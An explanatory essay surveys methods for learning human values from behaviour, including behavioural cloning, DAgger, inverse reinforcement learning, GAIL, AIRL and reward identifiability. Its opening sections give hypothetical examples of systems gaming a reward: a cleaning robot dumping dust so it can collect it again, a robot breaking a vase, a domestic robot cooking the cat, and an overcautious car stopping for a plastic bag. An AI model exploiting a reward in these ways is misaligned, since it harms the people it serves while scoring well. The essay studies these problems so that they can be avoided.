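# Benchmarks for learning human values from behaviour, and whether value learning limits advanced AI

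## What value learning is and how it could limit AI

Value learning is any method that uses data about people to teach an AI system what they want, instead of relying on a goal that a programmer wrote by hand. The data may be recordings of people at work, their choices between options, corrections or instructions. Researchers turned to value learning because hand-written goals tend to go wrong.

Suppose an engineer gives such a robot one point for every gram of dust it removes. The rule that hands out the points is a reward function: it gives a number to each situation or action, higher when the outcome is better by the chosen standard. The robot is the agent, the thing that acts. At each moment it is in some situation (where it stands, where the dust lies, how full its bag is) and takes one of the actions open to it, such as rolling forward or switching on the suction. The action brings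 a new situation and a new number. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it in much these terms. The robot's policy is the rule that says what it does in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so as to raise the total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

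If the flat holds 50 grams of dust, a robot that cleans once and stops earns 50 points (leaving γ aside). A robot that cleans, empties its bag onto the carpet and cleans again earns another 50 on every round, and the reward function doesn't penalise this. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this case from Russell and Norvig's textbook on AI. The engineer can patch it by subtracting a point for every gram the robot puts down. But the robot may still knock over a vase to get at the dust behind it, because the rule doesn't mention vases. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that an agent trained by reinforcement learning is indifferent to whatever the designer left out, so the designer has to specify what to do and also the much larger range of things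 not to do. People forget most of these requirements because an ordinary house already meets them, just as the vase is already upright when the robot arrives.

Even a designer who remembered to include everything people care about would have to decide how much each thing matters. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that when people are asked what they want from a self-driving car, they say it should avoid collisions. But cars built to be extremely safe drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. Sadigh has sat behind one that stopped in a San Francisco street for something like a blowing plastic bag.

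Simple machines escape the problem because they have no goals. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) points out that a Roomba executes a procedure its designers expect to work most of the time. If a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the Roomba will smear it across the room, which is a nuisance. Conn's other example is a capable domestic robot of the late 2020s that cooks the cat because its owner has asked for a high-protein dinner and there is no meat in the house.

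### Copying a person and inferring a goal

Alternatively, the robot can learn from demonstrations by its owner. A demonstration is a recording of someone doing a task, as a sequence of situations and actions. A robot with fifty demonstrations of its owner cleaning the flat could use them in two quite different ways.

Imitation learning trains a policy to act as the demonstrator acted. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a model predicts the owner's next action from the current situation, and the robot does whatever the model predicts. The program contains no explicit description of the owner's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that would explain the owner's behaviour, and the robot then works out its own way to score well by that function. Usage varies, and *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2022) classes IRL as the form of imitation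 learning that estimates a reward function. The distinction is still useful because much of the case for value learning depends on it.

If the owner cleans well, the two robots will behave much alike in the flat where the owner made the recordings, but they may behave differently if the furniture is moved. For example, if the owner always swung wide around a chair that has since been removed, a cloned policy may still swing wide there because the owner did, while a robot that has inferred "collect the dust and don't bump into things" will go straight. The second robot does this only if it has inferred the right explanation for the owner's behaviour, and a single demonstration often fits several. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot at the University of Texas at Austin watching a person place a fork to the left of a plate. At first the robot cannot tell whether forks go to the left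 of plates or on that particular patch of table, and it needs a few more demonstrations to work out which.

The robots also differ when the owner cleans badly. A perfect imitator misses the same corners as the owner, but a robot with the right reward function can outdo the person it learned from. Scott Niekum, who runs the Austin lab, has an algorithm meant to do this. It takes demonstrations that someone has ranked from worse to better and looks for what happens more often as they improve. Niekum told Quanta Magazine that a robot can use it to find the objective of an Atari game without seeing a perfect demonstration. Much of this depends on the ranking, which gives the algorithm information about the person's wishes that the recordings alone leave out.

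In some cases, a robot should neither copy a person's behaviour nor adopt the goal behind it. An owner who heads for the coffee machine every morning plainly wants coffee. A robot with a cloned policy would get coffee for itself, and so would one that inferred the owner's reward function and adopted it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this flaw obvious and easy to fix. The robot's fixed objective should be to maximise reward for the human, and it should use what it learns about coffee only to work out how. This fix is a separate step from learning what the person wants, and completing both steps does not settle whether the result is useful or safe.

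A machine can also do what a person wanted in the task at hand with a mistaken model of why the person wanted it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng studied tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade one aim against another. They assumed that an expert's reward function was a weighted sum of known features of the situation, and searched for weights that would explain the expert's driving. Their learner performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

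### Russell's problem of 1998

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. In 1998, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the reverse problem of recovering the reward function from behaviour. In his later paper with Andrew Ng, as quoted by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the learner has measurements of an actor's behaviour over time and must determine "the reward function being optimized". Formal versions usually also give the learner a complete model of the environment, so only the reward function is unknown.

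That paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, appeared in 2000 and names two uses for the technique. One is apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill by watching an expert. The other is scientific research into what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Neither use is a safety problem. The paper also reports that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty the field has faced ever since.

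Russell made his larger proposal some fifteen years later. By his account to Quanta Magazine, it struck him in 2014 that the purpose of AI was in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience. That left open how a machine would know what people's experience was like or what would improve it. A few months later, in conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he saw that a machine unsure of what people prefer could use a kind of IRL to learn more. His book *Human Compatible* reduces the idea to three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

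Under these principles, the machine treats an order as evidence about what someone wants, not as the goal itself. Russell told Conn that a robot with King Midas would have asked whether "everything" included his food, drink and relatives. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* describes a robot that is ordered to make paperclips and starts turning its owner's dog into them. When the owner shouts and lunges for the off switch, the robot takes the lunge as a sign that it is moving away from what the owner wants, and lets itself be turned off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, formalised the proposal mathematically as what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is.

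The proposal needs far better inference than the 1998 problem did. A roughly correct explanation of how someone drives can still be useful, but Russell's machines would act on their explanations, possibly with more ability than the people they serve. Russell himself warns that human behaviour is so far from rational that the preferences behind it may be very hard to reconstruct, and that those preferences change.

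### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The difficulty of value learning depends on how much the machine has to learn. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a spectrum. At the narrow end, the system learns a user's current subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. At the ambitious end, it learns her preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. With narrow value learning, the cleaning robot would learn which rooms to clean and whether to leave the papers on the desk alone. With ambitious value learning, it might conclude that the owner would live better in a dustier flat with the cleaning money spent on something else.

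The ambitious version is more appealing in theory but much less likely to succeed. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and the system would have to extend those answers to matters such as population ethics (how to value the existence of additional people) and technologies nobody has seen. The Arbital essay questions whether there is any unified "what I want" in many of these cases, and says it is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

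Narrow learning is more tractable, but it may not be enough for advanced AI. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will presumably want to use that ability, which goes well beyond correcting errors that the user would recognise. The essay argues that narrow goals cover more than they seem to. "Remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" is a goal that people already have, and a machine might learn it robustly without settling any deep question about value. A machine could also help people deliberate with fewer mistakes, and leave the big questions to that deliberation. This argument is more hopeful than demonstrated, and the essay grants that the relation between narrow learning and the control of superintelligent systems is not well understood. Much depends on whether a machine can learn "effective control" as easily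 as it can learn a simple goal such as keeping a Tuesday appointment.

Even successful ambitious value learning would not be enough to ensure that an AI behaves well. *What is ambitious value learning?* is an essay that treats the idea as a way of defining good behaviour. It assumes unlimited computing power and data, so that an experimenter can put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories, and see what they do. Without those assumptions, a machine might act on its estimate of human values before the estimate has settled, meet conditions so unlike its training data that the learned goal no longer holds, or optimise a correct goal badly.

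### What a benchmark has to fix

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing methods. A benchmark for value learning must specify the data, what the learner may see, and how to score the result.

Choosing the data includes choosing what the demonstrator is told to do, and this can make the same learning method look better or worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task on a grid with two areas of high reward. When the demonstrator acted only for its own benefit, it went to the best spot and stayed there, and the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. When the demonstrator acted to teach, it visited both areas and earned less reward, but the robot formed a better estimate of the rewards across the whole grid.

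The information given to the learner matters as much. A designer who supplies a full model of the environment and a short list of features that happens to include "broken vases" has already done a good part of the inference. Slate Star Codex retells an example of Russell's in which a robot concludes that a person values paperclips at 80 cents each, when the true figure is 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. No amount of data will teach the robot this pattern if its starting assumptions rule it out, but if they allow every conceivable pattern, it learns nothing general. A benchmark that builds in the right assumptions without saying so tests only the remaining inference.

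Designers of simulated tasks can write the true reward function themselves, hide it from the learner and use it only for scoring. Suppose the flat in the earlier example has 50 grams of dust, 2 of them behind the vase, where the robot can reach them only by knocking it over. The true reward is one point per gram collected and minus 100 for knocking over the vase. The best policy leaves the 2 grams and earns 48. A robot that has learned to maximise only the dust collected earns 50 − 100 = −50. Its regret, the true reward lost by following the learned goal instead of the true one, is 48 − (−50) = 98. A test that counted only dust would rank this robot above the best policy, by 50 to 48.

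Regret measures what the robot did, so low regret does not prove that the robot learned the right values. If the flat had no vase, both robots would score perfectly. To detect the difference between them, a designer has to change the flat after training or compare the learned reward function directly with the true one. No true reward function is available for real people, so someone has to judge the robot's behaviour.

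### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

A bottleneck is the factor that currently limits a result, so improving anything else helps little. People who call value learning a bottleneck for AI may have any of three results in mind.

The claim that value learning limits AI may mean that a capable system cannot be built without it. On this view, a robot never becomes good at cleaning because nobody can write an adequate reward function for housework and there are too few demonstrations to copy. If this is right, progress should stall on tasks where success is hard to specify, however much computing power developers add. That would be somewhat reassuring, because developers would also be unable to build a highly competent robot that ruthlessly pursued dust removal.

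Or they may mean that developers can build the system but cannot put it to much use. Sadigh's stalled car can evidently drive, but it assigns the wrong importance to a plastic bag, and few customers will want a car that blocks the street or makes its passengers sick. Evidence of this limit would be people declining to use skilled systems, or using them only under close supervision, because the systems keep misjudging what their users want. A developer who loses sales this way has a commercial reason to fix the fault.

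That reason is weaker in the remaining case, where the system works, people use it, and it does harm. Quanta Magazine's example is YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which was built to increase viewing time and, according to its critics, did so by steering people towards ever more extreme videos. But Slate Star Codex cites later studies that found the algorithm did not tend to radicalise viewers and may have done the reverse, though some people think earlier versions were worse. Even if the critics are wrong about YouTube, a company can profit from deploying a capable product to billions of people when the product's goal differs from what those people want. In this sense value learning limits only how safe AI is, and neither rising capability nor rising sales would be evidence that the problem had gone away.

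## How a program infers goals from behaviour

Any of these limits would come from what learning methods can and cannot extract from behaviour, and behavioural cloning extracts the least.

### Copying one action at a time

Behavioural cloning treats each moment of a demonstration as a separate training example, which pairs a situation with the action the demonstrator took. The program learns to predict the action from the situation, much as another program might learn to label photographs. Training takes few resources because the program doesn't have to try out any actions while it learns.

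A robot's mistakes affect what it sees next, unlike those of a program that labels photographs. If the robot turns slightly too far at a doorway, it faces a patch of wall that its owner never faced in the recordings, and its next prediction is close to a guess. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a bound on the effect of such mistakes that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits. The policy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT².

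If ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound εT² is 100, so the robot could get every step of a run wrong. Someone who checked the policy against the recordings would find only one wrong action in a hundred, and might expect one wrong step per run (εT = 1). The worst case happens if that one error in a hundred always falls on the first move and the robot never gets back to familiar ground. If the errors are spread evenly and the robot still never recovers, it gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen about predicting sequences, in which a second error can put the program back on track. His formula gives about 29 mistakes for the same numbers. Even short of the worst case, then, a policy that is 99% right on the recordings can easily be wrong for a third of its run.

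Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The program first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations and runs it. The expert then labels each situation the robot got into with the action they would have taken. The program adds these examples to its training data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. After a round or two, the data includes examples of how to turn away from the wall.

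With enough rounds, the extra loss falls to about uεT, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action loses one step, the extra loss in the example is 1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1 instead of 100. If the expert would need five steps to recover, it is 5. But a cleaning robot that falls down the stairs may lose the rest of the run, and when u is as large as T, the guarantee is no better than the one for plain cloning.

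Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a human expert supplied the labels, and on Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planning program did. It outperformed earlier approaches on both. DAgger needs an expert to be available throughout training, and the number of training rounds its guarantee requires grows with the length of the task. It also learns only a policy and does not infer the expert's goal.

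### Rewards that would make the behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell give the learner an expert's policy and a model of where each action leads. The learner then works out which reward functions would make that policy the best available.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, derives the condition in a few lines. Suppose the reward R depends only on the situation. The value of taking action a in situation s, and acting as the expert would from then on, is

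Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next situations s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and V(s′) is the total discounted reward that the expert goes on to collect from there. R(s) is the same whichever action the expert takes, so it drops out of the comparison. The expert's action a₁ is therefore optimal when

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

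for every alternative a. If the owner of the cleaning robot always goes from the hall to the kitchen and never to the bedroom, the kitchen must be at least as good a place to be next as the bedroom. Each situation and each rejected alternative adds one such inequality, and because V is itself a sum of rewards, the inequalities restrict R.

These conditions allow more than one reward function (a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all), so the program needs a further rule for choosing. One rule is to prefer the reward function under which the expert's policy beats the next best by the widest margin. Two of the paper's three algorithms assume that the learner knows the expert's entire policy. The third works from recorded trajectories, which are closer to what a robot watching its owner would have.

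### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng's learner can work without the right reward function because they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy can then be judged by how much of each feature it accumulates over a run, on average and with later moments discounted. They call these totals the policy's feature expectations.

Suppose the owner, while cleaning, averages 20 minutes on dusty floor and one bump into the furniture. A robot with the same averages gets the same score, whether a bump subtracts one point or fifty. If the averages differ slightly, the scores can differ too, but Abbeel and Ng prove that, if the weights are scaled to a fixed size, the scores differ by no more than the distance between the two sets of averages.

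Their algorithm needs recordings of the expert, the list of features and an environment in which it can run reinforcement learning. It starts with a random policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin, trains the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small margin. A designer can inspect the resulting policies and pick one, or the robot can draw one at random at the start of each run, in proportions that reproduce the expert's totals.

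The number of demonstrations that the guarantee requires depends on the number of features, regardless of how many situations the environment contains. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried any reward. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that repeated the expert's recorded moves, and moved at random wherever it had no recording, needed far more. The algorithm needed even fewer when they specified which regions carried a reward, but not how much. Some of the reduction therefore came from information the designers had put into the list of features.

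They also tried the method on a simulated motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice", which gave top priority to avoiding collisions, to "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced all five. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty style. Because the method takes the demonstrator's aims as given, it learned to cause collisions as readily as to avoid them.

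In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The weights behind the learned policy gave collisions a slightly positive value, about 0.009, although the driver was supposed to be indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng claim a guarantee only for the driving, not for the weights. They also could not score the driving against a true reward, because nobody had written one down.

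### Turning choices into probabilities

A person takes route A to work on 80 days out of 100 and route B on the other 20. A perfectly rational commuter would never take B if A were better, and would have no reason to favour A if the routes were equally good. If every observed action must be optimal, the only way to fit this behaviour is to treat the routes as equally good, which ignores how much more often the person chose A.

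Most later methods use Boltzmann rationality instead, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the reward. For two routes,

P(A) = exp(βR_A) / [exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)]

where R_A and R_B are the rewards of the routes and β says how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at a very high β the person almost never takes the worse route. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B gives

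P(A) / P(B) = exp(β(R_A − R_B)).

The observed ratio is 80/20 = 4, so β(R_A − R_B) = ln 4. With β = 1, the inferred difference in reward is about 1.39.

With β = 2, the same hundred days would give a difference of about 0.69, because the choices determine only the product of β and the difference. Setting β to 1 therefore fixes the unit of measurement. The program also can't infer from a difference of 1.39 what the person likes about route A. To learn that the person prefers route A because it has fewer traffic lights, the program would need data on the routes' features and on choices among more than two routes.

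Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper of 2007, turned this kind of reasoning into a method that returns a whole distribution over reward functions. The program starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward function before it has seen any behaviour. It multiplies the prior by the probability that a person with that reward function would have acted as observed:

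P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R).

Suppose the program considers only two hypotheses about the commuter, indifference or a preference for A worth 1.39, and initially gives them equal probability. After five days, four of them on route A, the preference has a probability of about 72%. After a hundred days, eighty of them on route A, the odds in its favour exceed 200 million to one. A robot that has watched for only a week can use the first figure to avoid relying heavily on its guess. If the commuter had taken A every day, the best-fitting preference would be infinitely strong, and the program would need a prior that makes extremely strong preferences unlikely to keep its estimate sensible.

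In a task with many steps, Q\* replaces the reward of the option. Q\* is the total reward a person can expect after taking the action and then choosing as well as possible. There are far too many reward functions to list, so the program takes a random walk among them that visits the probable ones more often. For each one it visits, it must solve a planning problem to find the best behaviour under that reward function, so the method takes a lot of computation.

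### Probabilities for whole routes

Applying the rule one action at a time can give equally good paths different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three paths from A to B that all have the same reward. At the first junction, one branch leads along path 3 and the other leads to a second junction, where paths 1 and 2 split. The two branches are equally good, so each gets a probability of 50%. Paths 1 and 2 then share the second branch's 50%, which leaves them with 25% each, while path 3 has 50%. The percentages would be different on the return trip. In larger networks, the most rewarding policy might not even be the most probable one.

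Ziebart and colleagues therefore apply the exponential to whole paths. If f_ζ lists how much of each feature path ζ contains (miles of motorway, number of left turns and so on), and θ lists the weights, then

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f_ζ) over all possible paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each of the three paths now gets a third. There is no separate β, because the size of the weights does its job.

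The name comes from the argument for this formula. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues get the exponential formula by choosing the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. They choose it because any other would make some paths more likely than the feature counts justify.

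To find the weights, the program maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations,

L(θ) = Σ log P(ζᵢ | θ)

summed over the observed paths ζᵢ. The gradient, which tells the program how to change each weight to raise the likelihood, is the observed feature counts minus the expected feature counts. The observed counts come from the recordings and the expected ones from the current model.

In the commuter's case, let the only feature be "took route A", so that its weight θ is the difference in reward between the routes. At θ = 0, the model predicts 50 days on route A out of 100. The recordings contain 80, so the gradient is +30 and the program raises θ. At θ = 1, the model predicts about 73 days and the gradient is about 7. At θ = 2, it predicts about 88 and the gradient is about −8, so θ is too high. The program settles at θ = ln 4, where the model predicts exactly 80. With many features, the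 program adjusts all the weights at once. When it finishes, the predicted feature totals match the recorded ones, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about performance applies here too.

The expected counts are difficult to compute because the number of paths through a road network grows exponentially with path length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path. They work backwards from the destination to calculate the probability of each turn at each junction, then forwards from the start to calculate how often a driver would use each road. They use an approximation when actions have random results.

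The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded by GPS over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described the kinds of road and turn. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, the program predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination. The route it rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.7% for the best version of the action-by-action model and 72.4% for the fastest route. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore added only about six percentage points to what a one-line, hand-written goal achieved. The program's advantage over the action-by-action model is clearer in the probabilities, because it gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability on geometric average. These figures measure how well the program predicted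 routes, and they don't establish whether the weights it learned are what the drivers cared about.

Ziebart later extended the method to environments with chance events. This version, maximum causal entropy, measures only how spread out the person's actions are in each situation, not the randomness of the environment. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

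### Learning against a classifier

Most of these methods contain one loop inside another. The outer loop adjusts the reward function, and the inner loop runs reinforcement learning to find out how an agent would behave under it. The inner loop takes little compute on a small grid, but with a simulated humanoid robot, each pass through it is a substantial training run.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned why researchers spend computation inferring a reward function when they usually want, and often measure, good behaviour. They proved that inferring a reward function by maximum causal entropy and then training a policy on it amounts to finding a policy that produces each situation-action pair about as often as the expert does. An algorithm can therefore aim to match those frequencies directly, without inferring a reward function.

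Matching them exactly would be a mistake, because a finite set of recordings omits most situations and the robot would have to avoid all the situations they omit. Their algorithm, GAIL, uses a looser comparison. The program runs its current policy and records the pairs of situation and action. It trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to estimate the probability that a pair came from the learner rather than the expert. It then adjusts the policy to produce pairs that the classifier labels as the expert's. It repeats these steps until the classifier does no better than chance. Because the classifier is applied to the policy's own runs, drifting towards an unfamiliar wall lowers the policy's score. Behavioural cloning lacks this correction. Unlike DAgger, GAIL needs no further help from the expert.

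Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two methods based on feature matching, on nine simulated control tasks ranging from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with very few demonstrations. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert's performance with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of it. On a task called Reacher, cloning needed less data than GAIL. The experts were programs that Ho and Ermon had trained on each task's true cost function, so the results don't show how well GAIL works when demonstrations contain human mistakes.

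GAIL needs few demonstrations, but it needed about as much practice in the environment as it had taken to train the expert from the true cost function. That matters a good deal if the practice wears out a physical robot. GAIL also doesn't produce a goal that a designer could reuse. If the policy matches the expert perfectly, the best possible classifier outputs one half for every state-action pair, and a score that is the same everywhere can't be used to train a second robot.

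Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, tries to get a reusable reward out of the same contest. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the classifier has a prescribed form:

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)], with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

D is now the probability that a step came from the expert, and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy would take the same action. The policy's reward at each step is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s). The function g estimates the expert's reward, and the function h absorbs credit for progress, such as points for getting nearer to the charging dock. h subtracts on leaving a situation whatever it added on arrival (after discounting), so it cannot change which policy is best over a whole run. Without h, the program might attach this credit to particular actions because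 of where they led during training. After someone moves the furniture, the same actions lead elsewhere and the credit is wrong. With AIRL, the designer can keep g, discard h and train a new policy in the rearranged flat.

The inventors of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) report that the rewards it learned transferred to altered environments where those learned by other inverse reinforcement learning methods did not. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that AIRL can find the true reward, up to an added constant, if that reward depends only on the situation and the search is limited to rewards of that kind.

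In practice, a learned reward may still fail away from the demonstrations. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, gave learners four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a plane. A useful reward would rise steadily towards the centre from every direction. The maximum entropy objective, on which AIRL also rests, gave high rewards only close to the recorded paths, so an agent starting elsewhere had no reward signal to guide it. Their alternative trains a policy on the current reward for a few steps, measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's, and works backwards through the training to adjust the reward. On two simulated robot tasks with unfamiliar starts or goals, its success rate was more than double that of the baselines. AIRL's claim concerns environments that respond differently to the same actions, whereas Szot and colleagues varied where the task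 began and ended, so a reward that works under one kind of change may not work under the other.

### Cost and scale in recent work

Adversarial methods reduce the computation needed for the inner loop by updating the policy a little after each change to the classifier, instead of training it to completion. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) says that AIRL, one such method, copes better with changed conditions and imperfect demonstrations but may still require a lot of computation.

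Bayesian methods now need less computation too. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a random walk with a much simpler computation at each step than earlier ones. The simpler computation also makes it easy to calculate which direction to step in, so the walk wastes fewer moves. In tests, the method scaled better than PolicyWalk, an older sampling algorithm. It also works in continuous spaces, where a robot's position can be any number and not just a cell on a grid. Earlier methods that could handle such spaces had to assume the general shape of the answer in advance.

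Much of the recent scaling in robotics has been of models that produce actions without inferring a reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a shift towards end-to-end systems, including vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Training such a model to reproduce recorded demonstrations is behavioural cloning with a much larger network and much more varied data. That should lower ε and make fewer situations unfamiliar, but small errors can still compound over a long task, and there is no learned reward function to inspect or transfer to another robot. Developers of language models often do fit a reward model, using people's comparisons between answers. Because people judge finished answers, fitting it requires no reinforcement learning in an inner loop.

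## Why the same behaviour fits many different values

All of these methods pick one reward function, or a range of probable ones, from a much larger set that fits the recordings equally well. For example, the commuter's 80 days on route A and 20 on route B fit a preference for A of 1.39 if β = 1 and of 0.69 if β = 2. But β could also be negative, which describes someone who tends to choose what is worse for them. If β = −1, the same choices give exp(−(R_A − R_B)) = 4, so R_A − R_B = −1.39, which means the commuter prefers route B.

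Watching for another thousand days would only confirm that the commuter takes route A four times in five, which all three values of β predict. Researchers call this an identifiability problem, because even unlimited data of this kind could not single out one reward function. A robot that plans the commuter's journeys will pick route A whether the difference is 1.39 or 0.69, but not if it is −1.39, so the robot needs the correct sign.

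### Rescaling and potential shaping

A change from one positive β to another only rescales the reward function, which never changes which policy is best. Potential shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, though it can alter the individual rewards beyond recognition. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each situation and replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ has the same role as h in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Over a whole run, its contributions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

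Suppose that route A crosses a park, route B follows the main road, each trip takes two steps, and γ = 0.9. If the commuter enjoys the park, crossing it might be worth 1 point, driving along the road 0, and arriving at work 10. Route A then totals 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and route B totals 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the commuter instead hates the park but loves arriving at work through the gate on the park side, crossing the park might be worth −8 and arriving through that gate 20. Route A still totals −8 + 0.9 × 20 = 10, and route B still totals 9. The potential is −10 in the park and 0 everywhere else. With β = 1, either commuter would take route A on about 73% of days.

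Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom this leaves when the person follows the maximum causal entropy model. In a task with 100 situations and four actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives four probabilities for each situation, of which only three are free because they add up to 1, so it fixes 300 of the 400. That leaves 100 numbers, one per situation, that can be anything. Whatever values V(s) someone chooses, the reward function

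R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

produces exactly the observed policy π. The policy therefore carries no direct information about how good each situation is for the person in the long run. The learner can't tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what it leads to.

Moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action can also leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose the commuter must choose a route before knowing the weather, and half of all mornings are wet. A park worth 1 point in any weather produces the same choices as a park worth 101 points when dry and −99 in the rain, because both average 1.

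Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, if β is known, Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and such shifts between outcomes. Neither changes the ranking of any policies in the environment where the person acted, so the ambiguity does not matter for a robot that uses the learned reward to plan there.

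A perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals less about their values. If the commuter took route A every day, a program could infer that A was the best route, but not by how much, or which route came second. The missing ranking matters if route A closes, or if training fails to find the best policy, which is common, because the robot then ends up with one of the others. If the commuter is inconsistent, the program can infer the size of the preference from the ratio of 80 days to 20. Skalse and colleagues found the same for comparisons, in which a person judges which of two short recordings is better. If the person's errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen. If the person never errs, the comparisons may reveal only an order, which is not enough for planning when outcomes are uncertain. The first result depends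 heavily on the errors having exactly that form.

### New environments

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can cause serious errors in another. In a city where it rains every morning, a park worth 1 point in any weather is still worth 1, while a park worth 101 when dry and −99 in the rain is worth −99. A robot that had learned the second set of figures would keep the commuter out of a park they like. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment, the learned reward can take any value and still fit the old behaviour perfectly. The result applies to robots trained in a simulator that differs slightly from the real world. It holds only if rewards can depend on how an action turns out, so a designer who rules that out in advance avoids this particular problem.

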